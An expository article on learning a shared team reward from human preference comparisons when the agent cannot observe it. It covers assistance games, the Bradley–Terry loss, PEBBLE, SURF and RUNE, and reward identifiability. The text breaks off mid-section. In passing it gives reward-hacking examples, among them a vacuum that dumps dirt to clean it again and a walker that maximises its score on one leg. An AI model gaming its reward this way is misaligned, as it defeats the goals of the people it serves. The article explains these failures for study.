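# Learning a team's reward from human preferences when the agent cannot observe it

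## The setting: a shared goal whose reward only the human knows

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward that scores each step. Normally a designer writes the rule that produces the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead judge the agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their judgements, and the agent trains on that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups that independently proposed it in 2011 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning, which is still common where the feedback consists of comparisons. The best-known application today is training large language models.

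In most work on preference-based learning, the person stays outside the task, watching clips of the agent and picking the better one. The problem changes when she also works in the task as the agent's teammate. Only she knows what the team is trying to achieve, and the agent never receives a score from the environment. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) describe their study of this case, *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, as the first to take preference-based learning beyond a single agent.

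### Two cooks in a kitchen

A cooking game illustrates the basic concepts. Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted it from the video game *Overcooked* in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and Bhambri and colleagues later used a modified version. A human and an agent share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points for both of them.

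The *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the players stand, what they hold, how many onions are in the pot and how long the pot has been cooking. An *action* is what a player does in one timestep. The six actions are moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. After both players act, the kitchen moves to a new state and the *reward function* assigns a number to what happened, 20 for a delivery and 0 otherwise.

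The reward at a single timestep is a poor guide to good play, since putting an onion in the pot earns nothing and yet no soup gets made without it. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole run. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards:

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Bhambri and colleagues set γ = 0.99 in their simulated driving and locomotion tasks. With that value, a delivery at timestep 50 adds 20 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 12.1 points, to the return, and a second delivery at timestep 100 adds about 7.3. A slow team therefore gets a lower return than a quick one that serves the same number of soups. Because policies and environments can both involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return.

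With two players, the return depends on both policies. The soup task is a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same reward, so one player's mistake lowers everyone's reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree. The agent chooses the branch where good coordination would give both players 8, but the human then chooses wrongly and both get 1. In their competitive version, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the human's error raises the agent's payoff from an expected 3 to 7.

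### The game with a hidden parameter

In the kitchen as described so far, both players could read the rules and know what a delivery is worth. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a common-payoff game in which only the human has that knowledge. Later authors mostly call it an *assistance game*. It is a tuple

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

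in which the superscript H stands for the human and the superscript R for the robot, or agent. The parts, with their meaning in the kitchen, are these:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, here every possible arrangement of the kitchen.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the agent. The two sets may differ, though both cooks have the same six actions.
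- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One parameter θ holds whatever information fixes the goal: which soup the human wants, say, and how much she minds the agent getting in her way.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward function, which turns a state, a joint action and a parameter into a number.
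- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability distribution over starting states and parameters.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

At the start of the game, a starting state and θ are drawn at random from $P_0$. Only the human observes θ, but both the human and the agent know the distribution. At every timestep, both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The agent's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, while the human's can also depend on θ.

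The definition idealises the human by assuming that she knows θ exactly and that θ never changes. It therefore excludes a cook who stops wanting onion soup halfway through the shift. Researchers still use essentially this definition. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) keeps the same tuple and lets the human move first in each timestep. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version in which the assistant observes only the human's actions.

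The agent in an assistance game receives a reward it cannot observe. Here, receiving a reward means that it counts in the total that defines a good policy, while observing it means that the agent has its value as data for learning. Work on *monitored* decision processes, where a separate mechanism determines which rewards become visible, helps to distinguish the two. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to make its rewards visible, but is penalized for doing so. Under the best policy, the agent walks to the goal without pressing the button and earns the positive reward there without observing it.

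### Restricted reward access

Bhambri and colleagues adapt this definition to learning from comparisons. They keep the states, actions, transitions, shared reward and discount factor. They add one quantity for how many policies the human is willing to follow and another for how much access the agent has to the policy she follows. Their tuple contains no $P_0$, and they describe the agent as having no knowledge of its objectives at the start. The agent therefore begins with an untrained reward model, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give theirs a set of candidate goals and a probability for each.

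They then add the problem's defining condition, *restricted reward access*. During training, the agent samples no reward from the environment and depends on an explicit procedure for learning one from human feedback. The *team reward* is the true reward for the joint task, which the agent cannot observe.

In outline, training begins with the human acting according to her policy and the agent, which knows nothing yet, acting at random. The program records the states and both players' actions, then cuts the record into short *segments*. It shows the human a pair of segments, called a *query*, and she uses her own reward function to judge which is better. Her answer is a *preference label*. In the kitchen, she would favour the segment in which she acts as she really does and the agent acts as she expects, provided that this combination brings the higher return. A neural network fits a reward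 function to the accumulated labels, normally under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a segment is more likely to be preferred the more its total reward exceeds the other's. The agent trains on this *learned reward*, and the cycle repeats.

Some agents that cannot observe the reward when they act are still trained on it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a Minecraft game in which the human has a house in mind and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. The assistant's policy takes no information about the goal as input, but during training in simulation, the program picks a house from a dataset, computes the true reward for each block placed or broken, and uses those rewards to improve the policy. Under restricted reward access, neither the policy nor the learning algorithm has access to the true reward.

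An agent that cannot observe the reward cannot learn the goal without some other source of information. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem in which rewards are never observable "hopeless". Here, the human's labels are the agent's only evidence about the goal.

In ordinary cooperative reinforcement learning, the agent can observe the team's reward. Carroll and colleagues trained their cooking agents on a reward of 20 points per delivery, and Bhambri and colleagues observe that research on human–AI teams commonly assumes this access. Teamwork is still difficult even with access to the reward. The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained through self-play did very well with agents like themselves and far worse with a model of human play. An agent with restricted access to the reward has the same difficulty coordinating and must also learn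 what earns points.

### Why the reward might be missing

Bhambri and colleagues write that an agent may lack a reward function because the function is hidden, is hard to specify, or fails to capture the goal completely. In practice, these three cases lead to rather different problems.

A hidden reward exists in usable form, but the agent has no access to it. Most controlled experiments use this kind of reward because someone has to be able to check the result. Bhambri and colleagues used no human labellers in their simulations. Instead, a script computed each preference label from a reward function that they had written themselves or taken from the simulator. The experimenter can then measure performance cleanly by running the trained agent and adding up the true reward it earned. But the "human" in the experiment has a goal that fits in a few lines of code.

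A reward that is hard to write down offers no such check. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would be for a robot that helps around the house, or for an autonomous car on a busy street. People can recognise good behaviour in these settings far more easily than they can state a formula for it. Even a correct formula may give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from. A cook who gets points only on delivery might wander for a long time before earning the first 20. Designers often add intermediate rewards, but an agent can then collect those without finishing the job.

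The remaining case is the most awkward because a written reward exists and looks fine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A similar problem arises in the kitchen. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds a layout with two possible orders, one for three onions and one for three tomatoes. Onion soup is the efficient choice because the tomatoes are far away. The researchers trained a pool of agents on the game's score, and every agent settled on cooking only onion soup. They then considered a human who dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes. An agent trained with the pool ignored what she was doing and added onions to her tomatoes. The mixed soup matched neither order and was worth nothing.

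Yu and colleagues treat the tomato-lover as biased. In their formal game, the agent keeps maximising the task reward while the partner maximises a separate hidden reward of her own, so the two no longer share a payoff. Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of an assistance game, her taste for tomatoes would be part of θ and would count for both players. An agent that steered her back to onions would raise the game's score but fail her by the standard of the assistance game. Bhambri and colleagues follow the assistance game in having the human set the reward function, including her wishes about how the team behaves.

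### What the agent actually maximises

The human and the agent share a payoff by definition, but the agent is never trained on it. $J_R(\pi^H, \pi^R)$ is the expected return under the team reward when the human follows $\pi^H$ and the agent follows $\pi^R$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi^H, \pi^R)$ is the expected return of the same policies under the learned reward $\hat r$. The team succeeds when $J_R$ is high, but training searches for the $\pi^R$ that maximizes $J_{\hat r}$. The team therefore has a common objective only to the extent that the same policies score well under both functions.

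The learned reward function need not match the true one in every value. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as a surrogate that researchers tacitly assume induces the same optimal policy as the true one, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that it does.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.9, a robot that has learned this makes 90 paperclips, worth 81. A robot that believes the human is indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50, and one that has her preference backwards makes 90 staples, worth 9. The human and robot receive the same payoff in each case, but its size depends on what the robot believes about θ.

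The shortfall in team reward between the best achievable policy and the one the agent follows is its *regret*: 31 for the robot that believed her indifferent, 72 for the one that had her backwards. A short calculation shows how regret depends on errors in the learned reward over a long task. Hold the human's policy fixed, and suppose that $\hat r$ is never off by more than ε, in any state and for any joint action. Then for any policy the two expected returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of the largest possible errors. The agent's policy may look better than it is by that amount, and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount, so

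$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.1 points per timestep, the bound is 20 points, the value of one bowl of soup. The assumption about the error is optimistic because it requires the error to be small everywhere, including in states that no query showed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that identical payoffs give the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim. They also argue that, unlike an employee, who brings his own desires to the job, an AI is misaligned entirely because of the difference in information, since people who could characterise the correct reward could program it in. Both points hold for an agent that optimises the true reward under uncertainty, but they carry over poorly to one that treats a fitted function as its goal. Such an agent has no built-in reason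 to find out where the fit is wrong, since a correction would not raise the number it is maximising. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that training on feedback makes the human an outside source of labels for a function that the assistant then maximises, whereas in an assistance game the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, which it never sees.

### Success, constraints and wishes in one number

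Bhambri and colleagues note that a team's reward can combine feasibility or environment constraints, a reward for the task, and the human's preferences. In the kitchen, these might be a rule against running into each other with hot soup, the points for deliveries, and the human's wish to have the area around the stove to herself. They add that preference-based methods have only fitted these jointly as a single function, and that combining several separate rewards is not trivial either.

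One of their driving tasks shows what such a function looks like. The human's car is in the left lane of a three-lane road. The agent has to overtake it and merge back in front, and the human wants it to pass through the far right lane, not the middle one. The hand-written reward is 1 when the agent is ahead in the human's lane and −0.5 when it is behind her there. It is 0.25 anywhere in the far right lane, and −1 in the middle lane when the agent is close to the human's car. The 1 represents success, and the gap between 0.25 and −1 represents, on the same scale, the human's preference for how the agent overtakes. The published values don't cover collisions, although the task description includes avoiding them; perhaps the simulator handles them separately.

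A comparison shows only which clip has the larger total. Suppose the cook takes off 3 points whenever the agent blocks her way. A clip with one delivery and four blockages then totals 8, and she prefers it to an uneventful clip worth 0. If she takes off 6 points instead, the same clip totals −4 and she prefers the uneventful one. She would give the same label if her real objection were that the agent had carried hot soup past her elbow, a matter of safety rather than taste, and the network receives only the label.

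Adding everything up also turns constraints into prices. If a dangerous manoeuvre costs 50 points and a delivery earns 20, then three extra deliveries pay for one dangerous manoeuvre, whether or not the human would ever accept that trade. A designer who can observe the task reward has a way to keep some of this apart. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent the environment's reward plus a learned term for the human's preferences:

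$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \lambda_H \, \hat r_t^{H}$$

Here the weight $\lambda_H$ controls how strongly those preferences count relative to the task reward. Someone still has to choose the weight, and the agent still maximises a sum, but the preference labels don't change the task reward. Under restricted reward access, the agent has no access to $r_t^{\text{env}}$, so it has to learn the whole reward from comparisons, including the value of a delivery.

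## How comparisons become a reward function

Early methods for learning rewards from comparisons worked on small problems, or on problems where researchers had already listed the relevant features by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a neural network instead, and trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from a few hours of human judgements. They describe their setting as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. When the human also acts in the task, the network takes her actions as input along with the agent's, but the fitting procedure stays the same. Bhambri and colleagues therefore applied three single-agent algorithms, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, to teams.

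### The training loop

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, set out the loop that SURF and RUNE also use. It begins without any human feedback. An untrained agent acts at random, and a human who sees two clips of a cook bumping into the counter has little to judge. The agent therefore spends its first 10,000 timesteps exploring, for an artificial reward that grows with the unfamiliarity of the state it reaches:

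$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the k-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the stored states, so the agent earns more the further it gets from the states it has visited. In a team, the human's moves also change the state, so the agent would presumably earn some of this reward for novelty she produced.

The program stores every state and action in a replay buffer. At regular intervals, it draws new queries from the buffer and shows each one to the human as a pair of short videos. She picks the one she prefers or calls the two equal. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that they could not compare two videos, and dropped those pairs from the data. The program then fits the reward network to all the labels collected so far.

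Each time the network changes, the rewards stored in the buffer go out of date because an earlier version of the network computed them. Training on a mixture of old and new rewards makes learning unstable. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these algorithms need far more of it. PEBBLE keeps the old experience and recomputes every reward in the buffer after each update. For example, if the agent happened to drop an onion in the pot while exploring, that step may have a reward near zero at first and a higher one after the network has learned from the labels that onions matter.

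The agent then trains on the updated rewards, and the program draws new queries that include its changed behaviour. Christiano and colleagues asked for labels throughout training, because a reward model that stopped updating led to bizarre behaviour. They halved the rate of requests each time the length of training doubled.

### One label and its loss

The network outputs a number $\hat r(s, a)$ for each timestep, where $a$ covers the actions of both team members. The Bradley–Terry model turns these numbers into a prediction of the human's answer. If $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that she prefers the first segment, then

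$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Only the difference between the two sums affects the result. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels, added up over all queries. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the human prefers the first segment, a single query adds this much to the loss:

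$$-w_1 \ln p - w_2 \ln(1-p)$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from her label. The segment she chose has a weight of 1 and the other 0, or each has 0.5 if she called them equal.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.0 over the first segment and 2.0 over the second. The predicted probability that she prefers the first is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2)$, or 20.1 divided by 27.5, which is about 0.73. The query adds −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss if she chose the first segment and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if she chose the second. If she answered "equal", it adds the average of the two, 0.81, and training moves the two sums closer together.

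A label changes the network more when it disagrees with the prediction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in sums is then 0.73 in size, compared with 0.27 when the label agrees. That slope is the same for every timestep in a segment. If the human prefers a clip in which the agent blocks her twice and then delivers a soup, the label raises the predicted reward for the blocking as strongly as for the delivery, and only other queries can distinguish the two.

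People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is far better. Under the plain formula, a label that contradicts a predicted difference of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, so a few mistakes could distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, the predicted probability of 0.73 in the example becomes 0.71, no prediction can exceed 0.95, and a contradictory label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

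The model also assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, whereas some later work assumes they judge it by regret. Unlike the agent's return, this total is not discounted. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the human as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, which seems harmless for clips of one or two seconds.

### What human labels achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never observed the task's reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, averaging three to five seconds per query. For comparison, the researchers also trained some agents on synthetic labels that a script computed from the task's reward, and others directly on that reward.

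On the robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 labels did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than the true-reward agent, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels were generally between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, but they were clearly better on one task, in which a four-legged robot called Ant has to walk. The instructions had asked people to favour clips where the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

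The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

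In these comparisons, the results with human labels come from a single run per task, while the others are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks. The comparisons are good evidence that the method works with real people, but only weakly indicate how much worse a person's labels are than a script's.

The researchers also had to keep the environment from revealing the goal. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn from that even if it never observes a reward. They removed these endings and replaced most of them with penalties that the agent had to learn about from the labels. A team experiment needs the same precaution, because if a kitchen reset after every delivery, the agent could infer from the resets which event mattered.

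For goals with no reward function, the researchers did the labelling themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 queries in under an hour, and judged the result by watching it. A longer run of 5,000 labels took about five hours. They estimated that this labour would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

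### PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE

PEBBLE contributes the initial exploration and the recomputed rewards. On three locomotion tasks with scripted labels, it needed 1,400 labels to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A re-implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues also added PEBBLE's two parts one at a time on a four-legged walking task, and each improved the result.

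They also labelled some clips themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries. In another demonstration, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human labels, it walked on two legs.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) increases the number of labels without asking for more. It uses the reward network to predict the answer for unlabelled pairs, and treats the prediction as a label when the network's probability exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. It also trims labelled clips at random, assuming that a person who prefers one clip to another would usually still prefer it if both were slightly shorter or started slightly later. With 400 scripted labels, SURF matched the performance of training on the true reward on a task in which a robot arm opens a window, while PEBBLE needed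 2,500 labels to do so.

That assumption seems safest when the reward accrues steadily, as in walking. In the kitchen, the 20 points arrive in a single timestep. If the human preferred a clip because it ended with a delivery, and the trim removes the delivery, the clip keeps its label even though it no longer shows the reason for the preference.

RUNE changes how the agent explores once labels have started to arrive. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three reward networks from different random starting points on the same labels. Where the three disagree, the labels have probably not settled what the reward is. The agent trains on

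$$r_t^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t \, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t)$$

The first term is the average of the three predictions and the second is their standard deviation, so the agent earns a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagree. These visits then supply material for new queries. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training, so the agent ends up maximising almost only the learned reward.

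The gains over PEBBLE are mostly modest. With 5,000 scripted labels, the success rate at opening a drawer rose from 0.94 to 0.99. With 2,500 labels, the success rate at unlocking a door rose from 0.64 to 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.40 over five runs. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so one run could account for a difference this large.

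### Labels from a script

Almost all of these results depend on synthetic labels. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that researchers need to evaluate algorithms quickly, which would be impractical with real people. Park and colleagues give a similar reason and add that human labels make the result hard to measure.

The simplest script always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. No person is that consistent, so B-Pref includes scripts with various flaws, and *RIME* (2024) gives their definitions. One rates two segments as equal when their totals are close. Another skips the query when neither segment has a high total. A "myopic" script gives more weight to the end of a segment, and a "mistake" script reverses its answer with some fixed probability. All of them still base their answers on the task's own reward.

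When a script computes the labels from the true reward, the agent still doesn't see that reward. But the same function later produces the score, so the experiment can only test whether the agent recovers a goal that someone has already written down. In the example of the one-legged walker, if a script had computed the labels from the benchmark's reward, an agent that learned to hop on one leg would have counted as a full success.

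A script can also judge things that a person cannot. The original robotics rewards penalised large joint torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people cannot see torque in a video. A script can also rank two clips whose total rewards differ by a hundredth of a point. The true reward may help the designer too. SURF's confidence threshold varies from task to task, and without a true reward, a designer cannot compare such settings by their return.

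Some experiments have used both human and scripted labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that two of its three methods performed similarly with either kind, while the third did much worse with scripted labels, and concludes that the two kinds are not interchangeable. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed as a tiebreaker for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, since a high-return clip can look clumsy or indirect. Because the volunteers could see the returns, people judging by eye alone would probably have chosen the lower-return clip at least as often.

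"Human labels" can also come from the researchers themselves. In *CLARIFY* (2025), which deals with pairs that are hard to tell apart, the authors answered 20 or 100 queries per run. The PEBBLE authors also provided the labels for their demonstrations. Someone who knows what the algorithm needs probably gives cleaner answers than a cook asked about soup during a shift.

### Choosing which pairs to show

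Ideally the program would ask about the pair whose answer would improve the agent most, but calculating this means averaging over everything the retrained agent might do, so most methods select pairs by uncertainty instead. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the predictions varied most. A pair for which the networks predicted a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of the human preferring the first clip would be chosen ahead of one for which all three predicted 0.73. PEBBLE normally picks pairs for which the predicted probability is close to one half.

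The benefits vary from task to task. Christiano and colleagues found that their selection rule did worse than random choice on some tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged walking task but not on two simpler ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared random choice with choice by disagreement on 12 tasks, using synthetic labels. On two of them, its own method did far worse when it chose queries by disagreement than when it chose them at random.

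A pair may also be informative about the reward but irrelevant to the agent's current behavior. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a remedy from earlier work, which is to draw the segments from recent experience. Synthetic labels may also make these methods look more effective than they would be with human labels. Pairs with a predicted probability near one half are often hard for a person to judge. A perfect script labels them as accurately as any others, but a tired person may guess.

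Much of the recent work still does not involve human participants. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates the uncertainty in the last layer of a single network instead of training several networks. Its method was tested on a standard mathematical function with a long curved valley, where each comparison shows which of two points has the better value. In five dimensions, the method needed 200 fewer queries than an older Bayesian technique to reach that technique's final error. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves bounds on regret for a related approach and chooses queries in batches, so that several people could answer at once.

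Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested their method with people as well as in simulation. Their robot first watches a human demonstrate a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop, and works out which aspects of the task it learned poorly from the demonstrations. It discards what it inferred about those aspects, keeps the rest, and picks queries that reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this recovered 13.0% more reward than standard query selection after five queries, and 11.3% more after ten. Twelve participants then answered ten queries for each of two tasks under each version of the method. Discarding the poorly learned inferences before querying raised the reward recovered, as did a short message telling participants which aspect the robot was unsure about.

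The study's conditions were easier than a real team's in two ways. The researchers told participants the four objectives, including keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, so the participants conveyed someone else's goal. The robot also received the correct list of poorly taught aspects and did not have to find them. In the simulations with one poorly taught aspect, the benefit of the messages peaked early and then declined, because people who attend to only one aspect don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the poorly taught aspect. A cook who wants both fast soup and space at the stove would also have to decide how much each matters.

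The number of queries is only a rough measure of the human's effort. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measured the average time per query and compared methods by total feedback time. Comparisons took longer to answer than the simpler labels used by a rival method, but they produced considerably better performance after 20 minutes of feedback. Comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety. Only the version in which people also gave justifications stood out on safety, after 40 minutes.

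In other settings, producing the behaviour takes far longer than judging it. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots, where a person has to physically try each new setting before comparing it with the last. Park and Collins assume two minutes per query, so 200 queries take 400 minutes. Their method learned from fewer trials than standard query selection, but so far only with 30 simulated users.

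*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having people pick the best of N options when human labels are scarce, so that more effort goes into each comparison. The paper says each pick takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons, so the method requires more effort than the paper suggests unless people can take in all the options at a glance.

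A person busy with the task may be unable to stop and compare clips. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) instead derived comparisons from scores that 50 people had given continuously while watching an agent learn. The scores drifted because people first rewarded any attempt and later expected results, so Ji and Chen compared scores only within five-second windows. Each window holds ten scored moments, which form 45 pairs, and close scores count as ties. Agents trained on the combined reward models of many evaluators outperformed agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. However, the agents had also received a sparse reward from the environment while people were scoring them, which an agent that cannot observe the team's reward would not have.

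### Training the policy on the labels directly

Some methods skip the reward network and train the policy directly on the preference labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) does this, and on average its method outperformed those that fit a reward first, with both human and scripted labels. O-MAPL applies the idea to teams of agents. These methods have fewer parts that can fail, but they produce no separate function for scoring unlabelled behaviour. PEBBLE needs such a function to recompute the rewards in its buffer, as does any agent that keeps training between rounds of queries.

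## What the comparisons leave undetermined

Several reward functions may fit the labels equally well, even if the supply of labels is unlimited. Researchers call a reward *identifiable* if enough data would single it out, or at least narrow the candidates to functions with the same best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. Some of these changes also leave the best policy the same, so the team loses nothing if the agent learns the altered reward, but others can lead the agent to a policy that is bad for the team.

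### Rewards that fit the same labels

Suppose the network's output rises by a constant c at every timestep. Over a segment of k timesteps, the total rises by kc. Both segments in a query normally have the same length, so the difference between their totals stays the same:

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)+kc\Big)-\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)+kc\Big)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)-\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)$$

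The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so no predicted probability changes, and neither does the loss.

In a cooking shift of fixed length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. But the constant matters if the agent can affect when the task ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent receives 1 per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Removing early endings, as Christiano and colleagues did, also makes the constant harmless.

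Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the noise in people's answers exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between clips of every length would determine the reward for everything except impossible events. Standard queries use clips of one length, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so it also does not change the best policy. It does change the predicted labels. If the rewards of two segments differ by 1, doubling makes the difference 2 and raises the predicted probability of preferring the better segment from 0.73 to 0.88. The frequency of the human's mistakes would therefore reveal the scale if we knew how careful she was. We don't know this, and a careful person with small rewards gives the same labels as a careless one with large rewards.

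Comparisons from a labeller who never makes mistakes can leave more than the reward's scale undetermined. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning w and losing 10. Gambling has the higher expected reward only if w is above 10. But a perfect labeller ranks the win above the safe choice and the safe choice above the loss whether w is 9 or 11, so the agent can't tell from her labels whether to gamble. A Bradley–Terry labeller would occasionally prefer the safe outcome to the win, about once in 8,000 comparisons of the two if w is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. These mistakes identify the reward, but only with far more labels than anyone collects. Longer clips should help, because she has to weigh a win against a loss when she judges a clip that contains both.

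*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious change. It attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and pays the agent for moving to states with a higher potential:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If γ = 1 and the potential is 5 for each onion in the pot, shaping gives the agent 5 for each onion it adds and takes 15 from the team when someone removes the three-onion soup. These rewards and penalties cancel over a shift that starts and ends with an empty pot, so we cannot tell from comparisons of whole shifts whether the reward includes them. We can tell from comparisons of short clips, since a clip may include onions going in but no soup coming out. Shaping does not change the best policy, and it may help the agent learn faster.

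### Summed reward or regret

All of this assumes, as the standard algorithms do, that people compare the reward summed over each segment. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge something else. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash has not happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

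In their alternative, people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the best policy afterwards. The regret of a segment is then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

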